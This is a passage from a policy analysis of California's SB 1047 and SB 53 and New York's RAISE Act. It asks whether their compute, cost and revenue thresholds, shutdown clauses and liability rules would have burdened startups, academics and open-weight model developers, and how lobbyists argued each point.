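Other amendments addressed complaints from companies of every size. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. It let them redact trade secrets from the safety protocols they published. It also exempted the protocols they gave the attorney general from public records requests, because a16z had feared that competitors would use such requests. The amendments gave the work of the proposed Frontier Model Division to an existing state agency,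 as the AI company Anthropic had requested.

Anthropic softened its position and told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most other organised opponents kept their positions. A coalition told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, asked for a veto, still citing harm to small businesses and startups. Engine, Chamber of Progress and Context Fund also signed a joint veto request, which the R Street Institute published in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

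Opponents who had said that the bill imposed duties on startups kept citing startups after Wiener removed the last realistic way it could do so. By the exemption test, this counts against them. It counts less against Engine, which was worried about the supply of models, a concern the $10 million floor did not address.

House Science Committee Democrats published a letter of 19 August to the speaker of the California Assembly, arguing that the exemption itself was a problem because, if only a few major companies had to comply, they might gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. Such capture does happen in other industries. Under the August text, however, the state agency could issue binding rules only on audits and on the compute thresholds, and it could not change either dollar floor. A captured agency might have been lenient with the largest developers, but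 it could not have imposed the bill's duties on a startup that trained its models for less than $100 million and spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

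## Academics, open-source developers and the reach of liability under SB 1047

The best argument that SB 1047 would have hurt small actors is that large developers would have stopped releasing the open-weight models that students, laboratories and startups build on. This argument accepts that the bill gave small actors no duties. But the bill would have required the original developer to take care that altered copies of its model did not cause a catastrophe, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

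### What the argument assumes

The final text of SB 1047, which AGORA reproduces, required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks or from a model acting largely on its own, and comparably grave events. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and its tests had to account for changes that other people might make to the model. It was unclear what a court would consider reasonable care when strangers could modify a model's weights on rented computers.

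Safeguards on open weights are easy to remove, but this matters only if the model can do something dangerous without them. If a model lacks the knowledge to help make a biological weapon, removing its refusals does not make it more useful to a terrorist. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, but the August amendments excluded harms that the developer's model had not materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the original developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous version from scratch.

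The developer's decision to release or withhold its weights depends on how the expected liability compares with the benefits of release. The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the model's computing cost but did not cap damages. If a developer puts the chance of losing a $500 million suit at one in 10,000, the expected cost is $50,000, trivial beside a $100 million training run. At one in 100 it is $5 million, and a cautious board would worry more about the worst case than the average. The final text also voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to users in exchange for access. This protected small firms from one-sided licences but left the developer with one fewer way to reduce its risk if it released the weights.

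The bill was meant to make developers withhold some models. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who supported the bill, argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of the bill were willing to let students go without a model that could help kill large numbers of people. The harder case is a harmless model whose developer cannot show that it is harmless because the available tests are poor.

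Small actors would suffer only if they had no good substitute for the models they lost. They could keep using copies they had already downloaded, so they would lose only future models from developers that the bill covered.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued on behalf of people who publish and use open models in a letter of 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit group that trains open models. They objected that developers would have to identify tests giving "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, and compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to ensure that nobody uses it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because the bill dealt only with catastrophes, but the complaint about derivatives was sound. A week later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard already familiar to courts.

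They also predicted in their letter that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the compute threshold, but did not mention that a model also had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. Still, they praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and asked for specific changes. They asked for less than most of the bill's opponents did, although they had a more direct interest in open models.

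### Fei-Fei Li's three claims

In an article of 6 August, Li predicted that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, that its "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, and that it would cripple academic research. Three days later CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, repeated her warning of a "death knell" for academic AI.

Li wrote that the bill held the original developer responsible if someone misused its model, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not foresee every use. Marcus replied, correctly, that the bill did not require them to, because it covered only critical harms and required reasonable safeguards against them, not complete prevention. A budding coder also would not have been a "developer" under the bill. Li was right that the original developer might have to pay for a catastrophe that someone else caused, but only if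 it had failed in its own duties.

She also described the bill as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, but the bill required both. If either had been enough, an efficient model from a small laboratory might have been covered just because computing power had become cheap.

Li's claim about academia had two parts. The first was that students might lose access to open-weight models, the indirect effect described above. The second was that universities might one day train covered models themselves. Public universities would probably have been exempt even then, because the bill defined a developer as a "person", and defined a person by listing private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A federal laboratory would have fallen outside that definition, and the University of California probably would have too. Stanford, where Li teaches,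 is private and would not have been exempt.

The bill also placed duties on operators of very large computing clusters, such as checking the identity of customers who rented enough computation to train a covered model. These duties applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, far more than academic clusters had.

Li's article called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, which would have helped academics directly. She had some reason not to count on it, because the bill's final text made it depend on a later budget appropriation.

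Fortune's author note described Li as a computer scientist and did not mention her startup, World Labs. The Financial Times had reported in July that the startup's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which was already campaigning against the bill. Fortune should have disclosed both connections. World Labs was unlikely to be covered, since a single training run at the bill's cost threshold would have used more than 40% of the $230 million it had raised by September. Her investor had a clearer interest in the bill's defeat than her company did, but her errors about the bill are a better reason to doubt the article than either interest.

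Marcus also pointed out that companies that can spend $100 million on a training run are not "little tech", but he did not discuss whether Meta would keep giving its models to Li's students.

### What the shutdown clause required

Li wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that might be "deleted". The bill required a model's developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and its definition of that term determined whether such deletion could happen.

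In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a definition of "full shutdown" that was still in the bill in early August. It meant stopping the training of a covered model, stopping "a covered model", and stopping all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz noticed that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, and concluded that developers would need a kill switch for every covered model, including those that other people controlled.

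Reading "a covered model" to mean every copy everywhere has some basis in the text but overlooks another definition. The bill counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, and the shutdown duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. It therefore did not extend to a copy of the weights on a student's computer. If "a covered model" had included every copy, the limit on derivatives would have had almost no effect. The committee also said that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model. It told open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

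The firm added that every model would need a switch, because developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered. But developers plan and budget for large runs in advance, and the bill based the cost of computation on prices at the start of training. Only a developer close to both thresholds would have been unsure whether its model would be covered.

On 6 August, Li misread an awkwardly drafted clause. Later that month, Wiener changed its second part to "a covered model controlled by a developer", after which no reasonable reading supported her interpretation.

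A court-ordered shutdown was a more realistic danger. In its letter of opposition, NVCA listed the use of a "kill switch" among the bill's penalties, although it quoted "hazardous capability" wording that the committee had removed in June. The July text did let the attorney general ask a court to order a model's full shutdown or deletion if the violation had caused harm or threatened public safety. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups relying on the model could suddenly lose access. This was true for startups using a model on the developer's servers, but those running their own copies could have continued. The August amendments dropped explicit mention of both remedies, though a court could still have issued an injunction.

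### Letters from Congress

In a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren made the open-weights argument more clearly than Li had. Lofgren is the committee's senior Democrat and represents part of Silicon Valley. She wrote that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies make them available, and that if the original developer is liable for misuse, "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models".

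She cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. She also argued that the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties. This was her strongest point, because poor tests might lead a developer to withhold a harmless model.

Her claim about kill switches was weaker. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time", but thousands of startups had already built products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw.

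Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz cited the same decision, along with Apple's delay of some AI features there. Both cases show that large companies withhold products because of regulation, but neither involved liability for modified copies. Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training, and the company still released its text models in Europe. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

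Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. He called the bill "clear" on this. The July wording was less clear than he claimed, but he was right about its effect. He also repeated that the bill did not apply to startups. He did not specifically address her main argument, that liability would lead large developers to stop releasing weights.

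Four days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Governor Newsom. Government Technology reported that they asked him to veto the bill if it reached him. Wiener announced his last major amendments the same day. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, replied to them in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that if someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, responsibility for its safety passed to that person. This was broadly correct, but almost all fine-tuners spend far less, and the original developer would have remained responsible for their versions.

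The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley gave a similar warning after the legislature passed the bill. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he said that companies releasing open-source code cannot track what others change or ensure that an "off switch" still works. He acknowledged that the amendments had reduced the harm but thought compliance would remain "a significant burden".

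By then the bill no longer required an off switch for copies outside the developer's control, and developers had to report safety incidents only for the original model and the derivatives they controlled. But they still had to take reasonable care that the actions of all derivatives could be traced to them, as far as reasonably possible. This is difficult with open weights, because a user can remove most identifying marks. Lemley's concern about tracking was therefore partly justified for a company like Meta, but it did not apply to a startup that released a model costing $5 million.

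### Would the bill have covered any open-weight model?

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July, was the largest major open-weight model of 2024. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so training the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than two fifths of the bill's threshold for new models. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the computation would have cost about $53 million, roughly half the cost threshold.

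No open-weight model from 2024 is known to have passed the compute threshold, so the bill would not have covered the models that students and startups were using that summer. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027, but Llama 3.1 would still have been exempt because it cost too little to train.

Critics writing in August 2024 had better grounds for worrying that the bill would cover the next generation of Llama models. At the end of July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computation as Llama 3. That would have been nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the bill's threshold.

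Developers instead turned to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. The calculation for these models counts only those active parameters.

| Open-weight model | Developer and release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
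| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, April 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |

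These estimates leave out some later training, such as reinforcement learning, but that training would have to use many times as much compute as the original run to bring the total to 10^26 FLOP. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, over ten times as many as GLM-5 used. Meta also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens. At 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, and Meta did not release it with the other Llama 4 models.

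Mistral's Large 4, from October 2026, is closer to the threshold than the other recent models. If Mistral used all its chips throughout, including the three extra weeks before release, the total compute was about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed, the total would have been below 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The most likely exception is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI. Outside estimates put its training compute at several times 10^26 FLOP, and Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would make it open source in about six months. That would make it an open-weight model over the threshold, but xAI is one of the best-funded AI companies in the world.

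SB 1047's liability would therefore have applied to few, if any, of the open-weight models that small actors used in the two years after the veto. The critics could not have known this in 2024, and their forecast was reasonable, but the bill would probably have done much less damage to open models than they predicted.

Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models during 2025 even though the bill had not become law. This does not show what effect the bill would have had.

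### Why Meta withheld weights without the liability

Meta also became less open after the veto. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released its next flagship model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. No American law made Meta liable for modified copies in the way SB 1047 would have.

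Zuckerberg cited safety, and he had said in 2024 that Meta might stop releasing weights if its models became too dangerous. Commercial reasons probably mattered too. He had also argued that year that Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. By 2026 Meta was spending far more on AI, Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and competitors could learn from whatever Meta published.

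Students lost much of their access to open models even without the bill, which weakens the prediction that the bill would have caused that loss. Liability might still have led Meta to close its models a year earlier, or made it less willing to open them again.

Small actors could also replace Llama with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. A university that avoids Chinese models for security reasons has fewer options, so losing Llama could still hurt some laboratories.

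### Negligence law and small developers

Li's warning that a budding coder might have to pay for someone else's misuse describes existing law better than it describes SB 1047. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has held people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, with no compute, cost or revenue threshold.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open model to recommend drug doses and publishes it untested, and a patient who follows its advice is poisoned. The patient could sue, but to win would have to prove that the hobbyist owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. If a criminal had used the model to hurt someone, the case would be harder to win, because the court would also ask whether the hobbyist could have foreseen the crime. Courts have decided few such cases about AI models, so small developers cannot be sure how much legal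 risk they run.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argued that the bill only clarified this existing duty. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, noting that contracts govern most software and that California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses between the parties to a contract. That is correct, but it gives developers little protection from liability for the harms the bill covers. A person injured in a chemical attack has no contract with the model's developer and has suffered more than a financial loss. An open-source licence that disclaims all liability does not bind that person either.

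The firm was right that SB 1047 would have added to existing law. The attorney general could have sued without waiting for a victim to sue, and in some cases before any harm had occurred. Developers would also have had to publish safety protocols, making it easier to show that they had broken their own rules. These additions would have applied to developers of covered models and, in part, to operators of large computing clusters. The bill would have left all other legal duties unchanged, so a hobbyist's exposure to negligence suits would have barely changed.

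The bill might have affected small developers indirectly, because a court deciding whether one had been careful might have looked at the protocols that large developers published under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz raised a related worry about the guidelines that a proposed advisory committee on open-source AI might issue. But reasonable care depends on the circumstances, and a court would have had little reason to expect a student to run the same tests as Google.

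### A veto for leaving out smaller models

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Opponents had complained throughout the summer that it would burden small developers, but his message did not mention startups, open-source developers or liability for modified models. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was instead that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

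Newsom's veto message may not give all his reasons. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, had also urged a veto. Newsom shared the opponents' concern about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. But he rejected the view that California should leave AI regulation to Congress, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked Li to help lead the work on new safeguards.

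His criticism of the thresholds had some merit. DeepSeek-V3, released three months later, was among the strongest open-weight models in the world, but its training used only about 3% of the computation in SB 1047's threshold, so the bill's duties would not have applied to it. A rule that covered models of that size would also cover many more startups and perhaps some universities, which the bill's opponents had said they wanted to prevent.

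Newsom preferred rules based on how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that a state cannot enforce limits on use once a dangerous model is in users' hands. This is a serious problem for open-weight models. Rules based on use would also have placed direct duties on many small firms that SB 1047 exempted. A ten-person startup selling software that helps doctors choose treatments would have had to comply, even if it had never trained a model.

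## Revenue thresholds in California and New York, 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out smaller models. The frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 nevertheless gave small companies more protection, because legislators in both states added a revenue threshold to the compute threshold. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of startups, publicly asked for revenue thresholds in May 2025.

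### The argument for counting revenue

Guido Appenzeller, one of the firm's investing partners, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, made the proposal in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025). They wrote that legislators often asked them how to exempt startups from a bill. They argued that compute and cost thresholds would not exempt startups, because small teams build costly models and because it is often unclear what a model cost.

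A model's cost is unclear when several companies contribute to it. If developer A spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that developer B pre-trained for $40 million, A's model could count as costing $10 million or $50 million. A developer that combines models from two others to make an image generator may not know what the others spent.

Appenzeller and Perault cite the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 70B on about one million worked solutions generated by DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, but estimate a total closer to $1 billion if all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research and development on the underlying models is included.

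The lower figure is plausible. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the run would cost about $1,000 if each solution averaged 1,700 tokens, and a few thousand dollars if they were longer. The higher figure depends on an accounting method that neither SB 1047 nor New York's bill used, since both counted only the cost of computation, at market rates. New York's bill also imposed duties only on a company that had *itself* spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. In the first example, A's own spending is $10 million, regardless of what B spent.

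Appenzeller and Perault also estimated that as much as 90% of a model's total cost comes before the final run, in experiments, data work and failed attempts. They concluded that even a $100 million threshold could cover small developers. But if a bill counts only the final run, their estimate implies that the threshold is less likely to cover small developers, since a company whose final run costs $100 million may have spent up to $1 billion on the model.

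Critics had a better case against thresholds based on computation alone. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a podcast a16z released after SB 53 became law, Appenzeller called any fixed number "a time bomb" because a single chip would eventually reach it. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If chips became 1,000 times faster every decade, as he estimated they recently had, one chip would need eight years in 2035 and three days in 2045. Part of the gain in his figures comes from a switch to less precise arithmetic, so the real pace is slower, but the threshold would still become outdated within a few decades. He gave 10^23 FLOP as an example of a threshold and recalled a California draft with that number, but California's drafts used 10^26, a thousand times as much.

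By contrast, a company earns revenue only once it has a product that people pay for, and a company with enough revenue can hire lawyers. Appenzeller and Perault acknowledged that revenue can also be a misleading measure, because a young company may spend everything it earns on training.

### Where to set the line

The May article discussed three figures but did not recommend one. The highest was $550 billion, from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a failed federal bill on large platforms. The bill applied this figure to either annual US sales or market value. Applied to revenue alone, it would have exempted Google, Microsoft and Meta.

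A Texas legislator had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 billion, which Appenzeller and Perault thought would probably separate startups from larger companies. A frontier AI rule with that threshold would have covered Google and Meta but exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models had prompted such rules. OpenAI took in about $4 billion in 2024, and Anthropic took in less than $1 billion. The threshold would also have exempted xAI, in which a16z had invested.

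The third figure, $5 million, came from a Colorado proposal. Appenzeller and Perault objected that it would cover many startups, and they were right, since a company can earn that much from a few dozen business customers. A $5 million threshold would cover fewer startups in a law that also had a compute threshold, because a startup with that much revenue is unlikely to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

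### How SB 53 acquired two tiers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Fei-Fei Li helped lead, appeared on 17 June 2025. Ion Stoica, who had signed the open letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, both reviewed a draft. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They advised legislators to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, such as revenue or headcount to shelter startups, or test results to prevent misuse. They also warned that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could look small by measures such as headcount.

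They also warned that if a company alone decides whether a law covers it, many companies may decide that it does not, as happened under an earlier New York law on AI. This difficulty applies to revenue thresholds. Appenzeller and Perault called revenue easier to administer than training cost. That is true for a company's own accountants, but most of the leading AI developers were private, and private companies seldom publish their revenue.

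Wiener's new bill, SB 53, required developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its shutdown requirement, which had been among Li's main objections. The early July version of the bill covered anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reports that Wiener agreed to add a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic had mentioned the same figure on 7 July in its proposal for transparency rules.

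The July amendments also left unclear whose computation counted towards the 10^26 FLOP, which included fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training run. A software company with $150 million in revenue might therefore have become a "large developer" by cheaply fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. By September the bill defined a frontier developer as one that had itself used, or intended to use, that much computation. This protected fine-tuners of every size and resolved the question about shared costs that a16z had raised in May.

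The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, describes the other concessions. Wiener raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also removed the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered. Startups had feared that an official could lower the threshold alone under SB 1047, but a state department could now only recommend changes to the Legislature.

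The final bill placed some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and more on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a website and a way to make contact | Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
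| Safety plan | None required | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Models used inside the company | None, apart from incidents | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Staff who report dangers | No retaliation | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
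| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false about following the safety plan |
| Fines | None under the bill's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

In the podcast, Appenzeller described a typical startup in a16z's portfolio as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science, for whom an impact report would be a major task. SB 53 would require such a team to write a safety plan only if it trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue. If it trained a frontier model but earned less, it would have to publish a page of facts that most developers release anyway.

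### Laboratories with money but no sales

A revenue threshold mainly benefits laboratories that have raised large sums but sell little or nothing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to release no product before building superintelligent AI. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $139 million at 2025 prices, so either company could have paid for several.

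Under SB 53, a laboratory like these would have only the lighter duties, and it would have to publish the page of facts only when it released a model. If it kept the model to itself, it would mainly have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would not have to send the state its assessments of the risks from internal use, even though it used the model only internally.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both laboratories and led the round for Thinking Machines. In the podcast, Appenzeller said that some of the firm's startups had spent $100 million on training within their first year. A cost threshold might cover such companies, while a revenue threshold gives them years to grow before the rules apply. A revenue threshold is reasonable if the aim is to encourage competition with Google and OpenAI, but it is harder to defend as a safety policy, because a model can be just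 as dangerous when its developer has no customers.

Speakers on the podcast also complained about the $500 million threshold. Appenzeller mentioned a company with only tens of employees that had reached an annual run rate of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months. Perault said that SB 53 would put such a company "in the same compliance bucket as Google".

That would be true only if the company had also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which few software companies have done. A run rate also differs from annual revenue because it multiplies the latest month's sales by twelve, whereas SB 53 counts what a company took in over the previous calendar year. If monthly sales rose steadily from zero to $42 million over 15 months, the company would have taken in about $317 million in the last twelve. It would probably cross the threshold a year later, and by then it could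 afford a compliance lawyer. Perault acknowledged that many legislators would want that result.

A revenue threshold protects large private universities less. Stanford, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year. Assuming tuition and research grants count as revenue, SB 53 would treat it as a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so only the compute threshold exempts such universities.

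### Trade groups against the small-firm exemption

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047 would hurt academic AI and that no amendment could fix it. In September 2025 it took a softer position on SB 53, opposing the bill unless Wiener amended it. SB 53's narrower duties probably explain the change better than its treatment of startups, because the Chamber objected to the exemption.

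The Chamber and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wrote in a joint letter that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build dangerous models, and cited DeepSeek and the *California Report*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter.

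Someone can believe both that safety rules burden small firms and that exempting those firms is dangerous. The three groups presented their view of small developers as consistent with their position on SB 1047, not as a new argument. But a legislator who exempted small firms to relieve the burden would still have faced the objection that the exemption was dangerous, and no law that regulates only large developers could satisfy both complaints. By the exemption test, exempting small firms was not enough to end these groups' opposition.

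DeepSeek was also a poor example, because removing the revenue threshold would not have brought it under the bill. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base of its well-known reasoning model, took about 3% of the computation in SB 53's threshold. Only a much lower compute threshold would have covered it, and that would have covered more startups too. The three groups also wrote that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but it placed lighter duties on developers with less revenue who trained models using more than 10^26 FLOP.

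They made one request that would have helped small actors indirectly, asking that the bill end a developer's duties when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. The bill left unclear whether the developer of an open-weight model would have to report an incident involving a copy that someone else had altered. But the stakes were much lower than under SB 1047, because SB 53 did not make the developer liable for the resulting harm.

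The committee's September list of opponents included only business associations, and no individual startup, university or open-source project. The supporters included Elicit and Depict.ai, two small AI companies that had also backed SB 1047, and the University of California, which had its own interest in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. Anthropic also endorsed the bill and praised its exemptions for startups and smaller companies. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

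### New York's first text and its clause on distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, relied on training costs until its last stage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 27 March, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. Any model distilled from a frontier model also counted, regardless of cost. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

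Legislators passed an amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June. It moved the $5 million figure into the definition of distilled models, so a distilled model that cost less no longer counted as a frontier model. It also defined computing cost as the cost of the final training run. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the text, called the cost definition "as clear and generous as one could hope" and concluded that the main threshold would apply to only a handful of frontier laboratories.

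A startup that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have passed the $5 million threshold and made a frontier model, but it would not have become a large developer. To reach the $100 million total, it would have had to train 17 such models. The $5 million clause mattered more for companies that were already large developers, because it extended their duties to the smaller models they distilled from their biggest ones.

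Perault said in the podcast that adding up training costs over an unlimited period would eventually make "every startup" liable. That misdescribed the bill, which counted only the cost of training frontier models. A startup that spent $10 million a year on ordinary models would still have a total of zero after 20 years.

The bill left one way for a small company to acquire duties without spending $100 million on training. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the large developer. A startup that bought a failed laboratory's model might therefore have been covered. Ordinary users of open-weight models would not have been, because the developers of such models normally keep some rights.

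Every version exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. A university that trained a commercial model would still have been covered, but the exemption dealt with the direct threat to academics that Li had foreseen in 2024.

### Jack Clark and Alex Bores

After the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised some of its key definitions as too broad or unclear, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. He also warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, and called this "a real risk to smaller companies".

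The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that "an army of lobbyists" was portraying the bill as a burden for startups and that Clark's wording perpetuated a falsehood. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computation for the final training runs of frontier models.

Bores was right about startups in the ordinary sense, but Clark had a point if he meant the smallest companies that the bill covered. The March version had limited fines to 5% of what a developer had spent on computation for its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. The June version replaced these percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. This raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for those that had spent more. For example, the maximum first fine rose from $6 million to $10 million for a developer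 that had spent $120 million, and fell from $100 million to $10 million for one that had spent $2 billion.

These were maximums, and the bill tied each fine to the severity of the violation, so a $10 million fine for a late document was unlikely. Clark could have asked legislators to restore the percentages, but he preferred a single national rule, with any state laws limited to transparency. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 three months later fit that view, since SB 53 was a transparency bill and fined only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

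### The trade groups and the AI Alliance

Several of the groups that had opposed SB 1047 also opposed the RAISE Act. Chamber of Progress, Engine, NetChoice, CCIA and others signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. CCIA also called for a veto, according to Transformer. Bores accused a16z of phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out against the bill.

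The American Innovators Network, a newer coalition of young AI companies and venture capital firms including a16z, sent legislators a memo in June against the RAISE Act and other AI bills. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) quotes the network's claim to support "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications". a16z's opposition to the RAISE Act was consistent with the May article, because the bill then had cost and compute thresholds but no revenue threshold. It is less clear what the bill would have required of the network's young companies.

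The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with dozens of companies and universities, objected to the bill's indirect effects. In a letter of 10 June on behalf of open-source model providers, developers, academic experts and non-profits, the AI Alliance (2025) warned that the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in New York. In its own summary of the letter, the group said the bill placed liability on developers "for downstream uses they cannot control".

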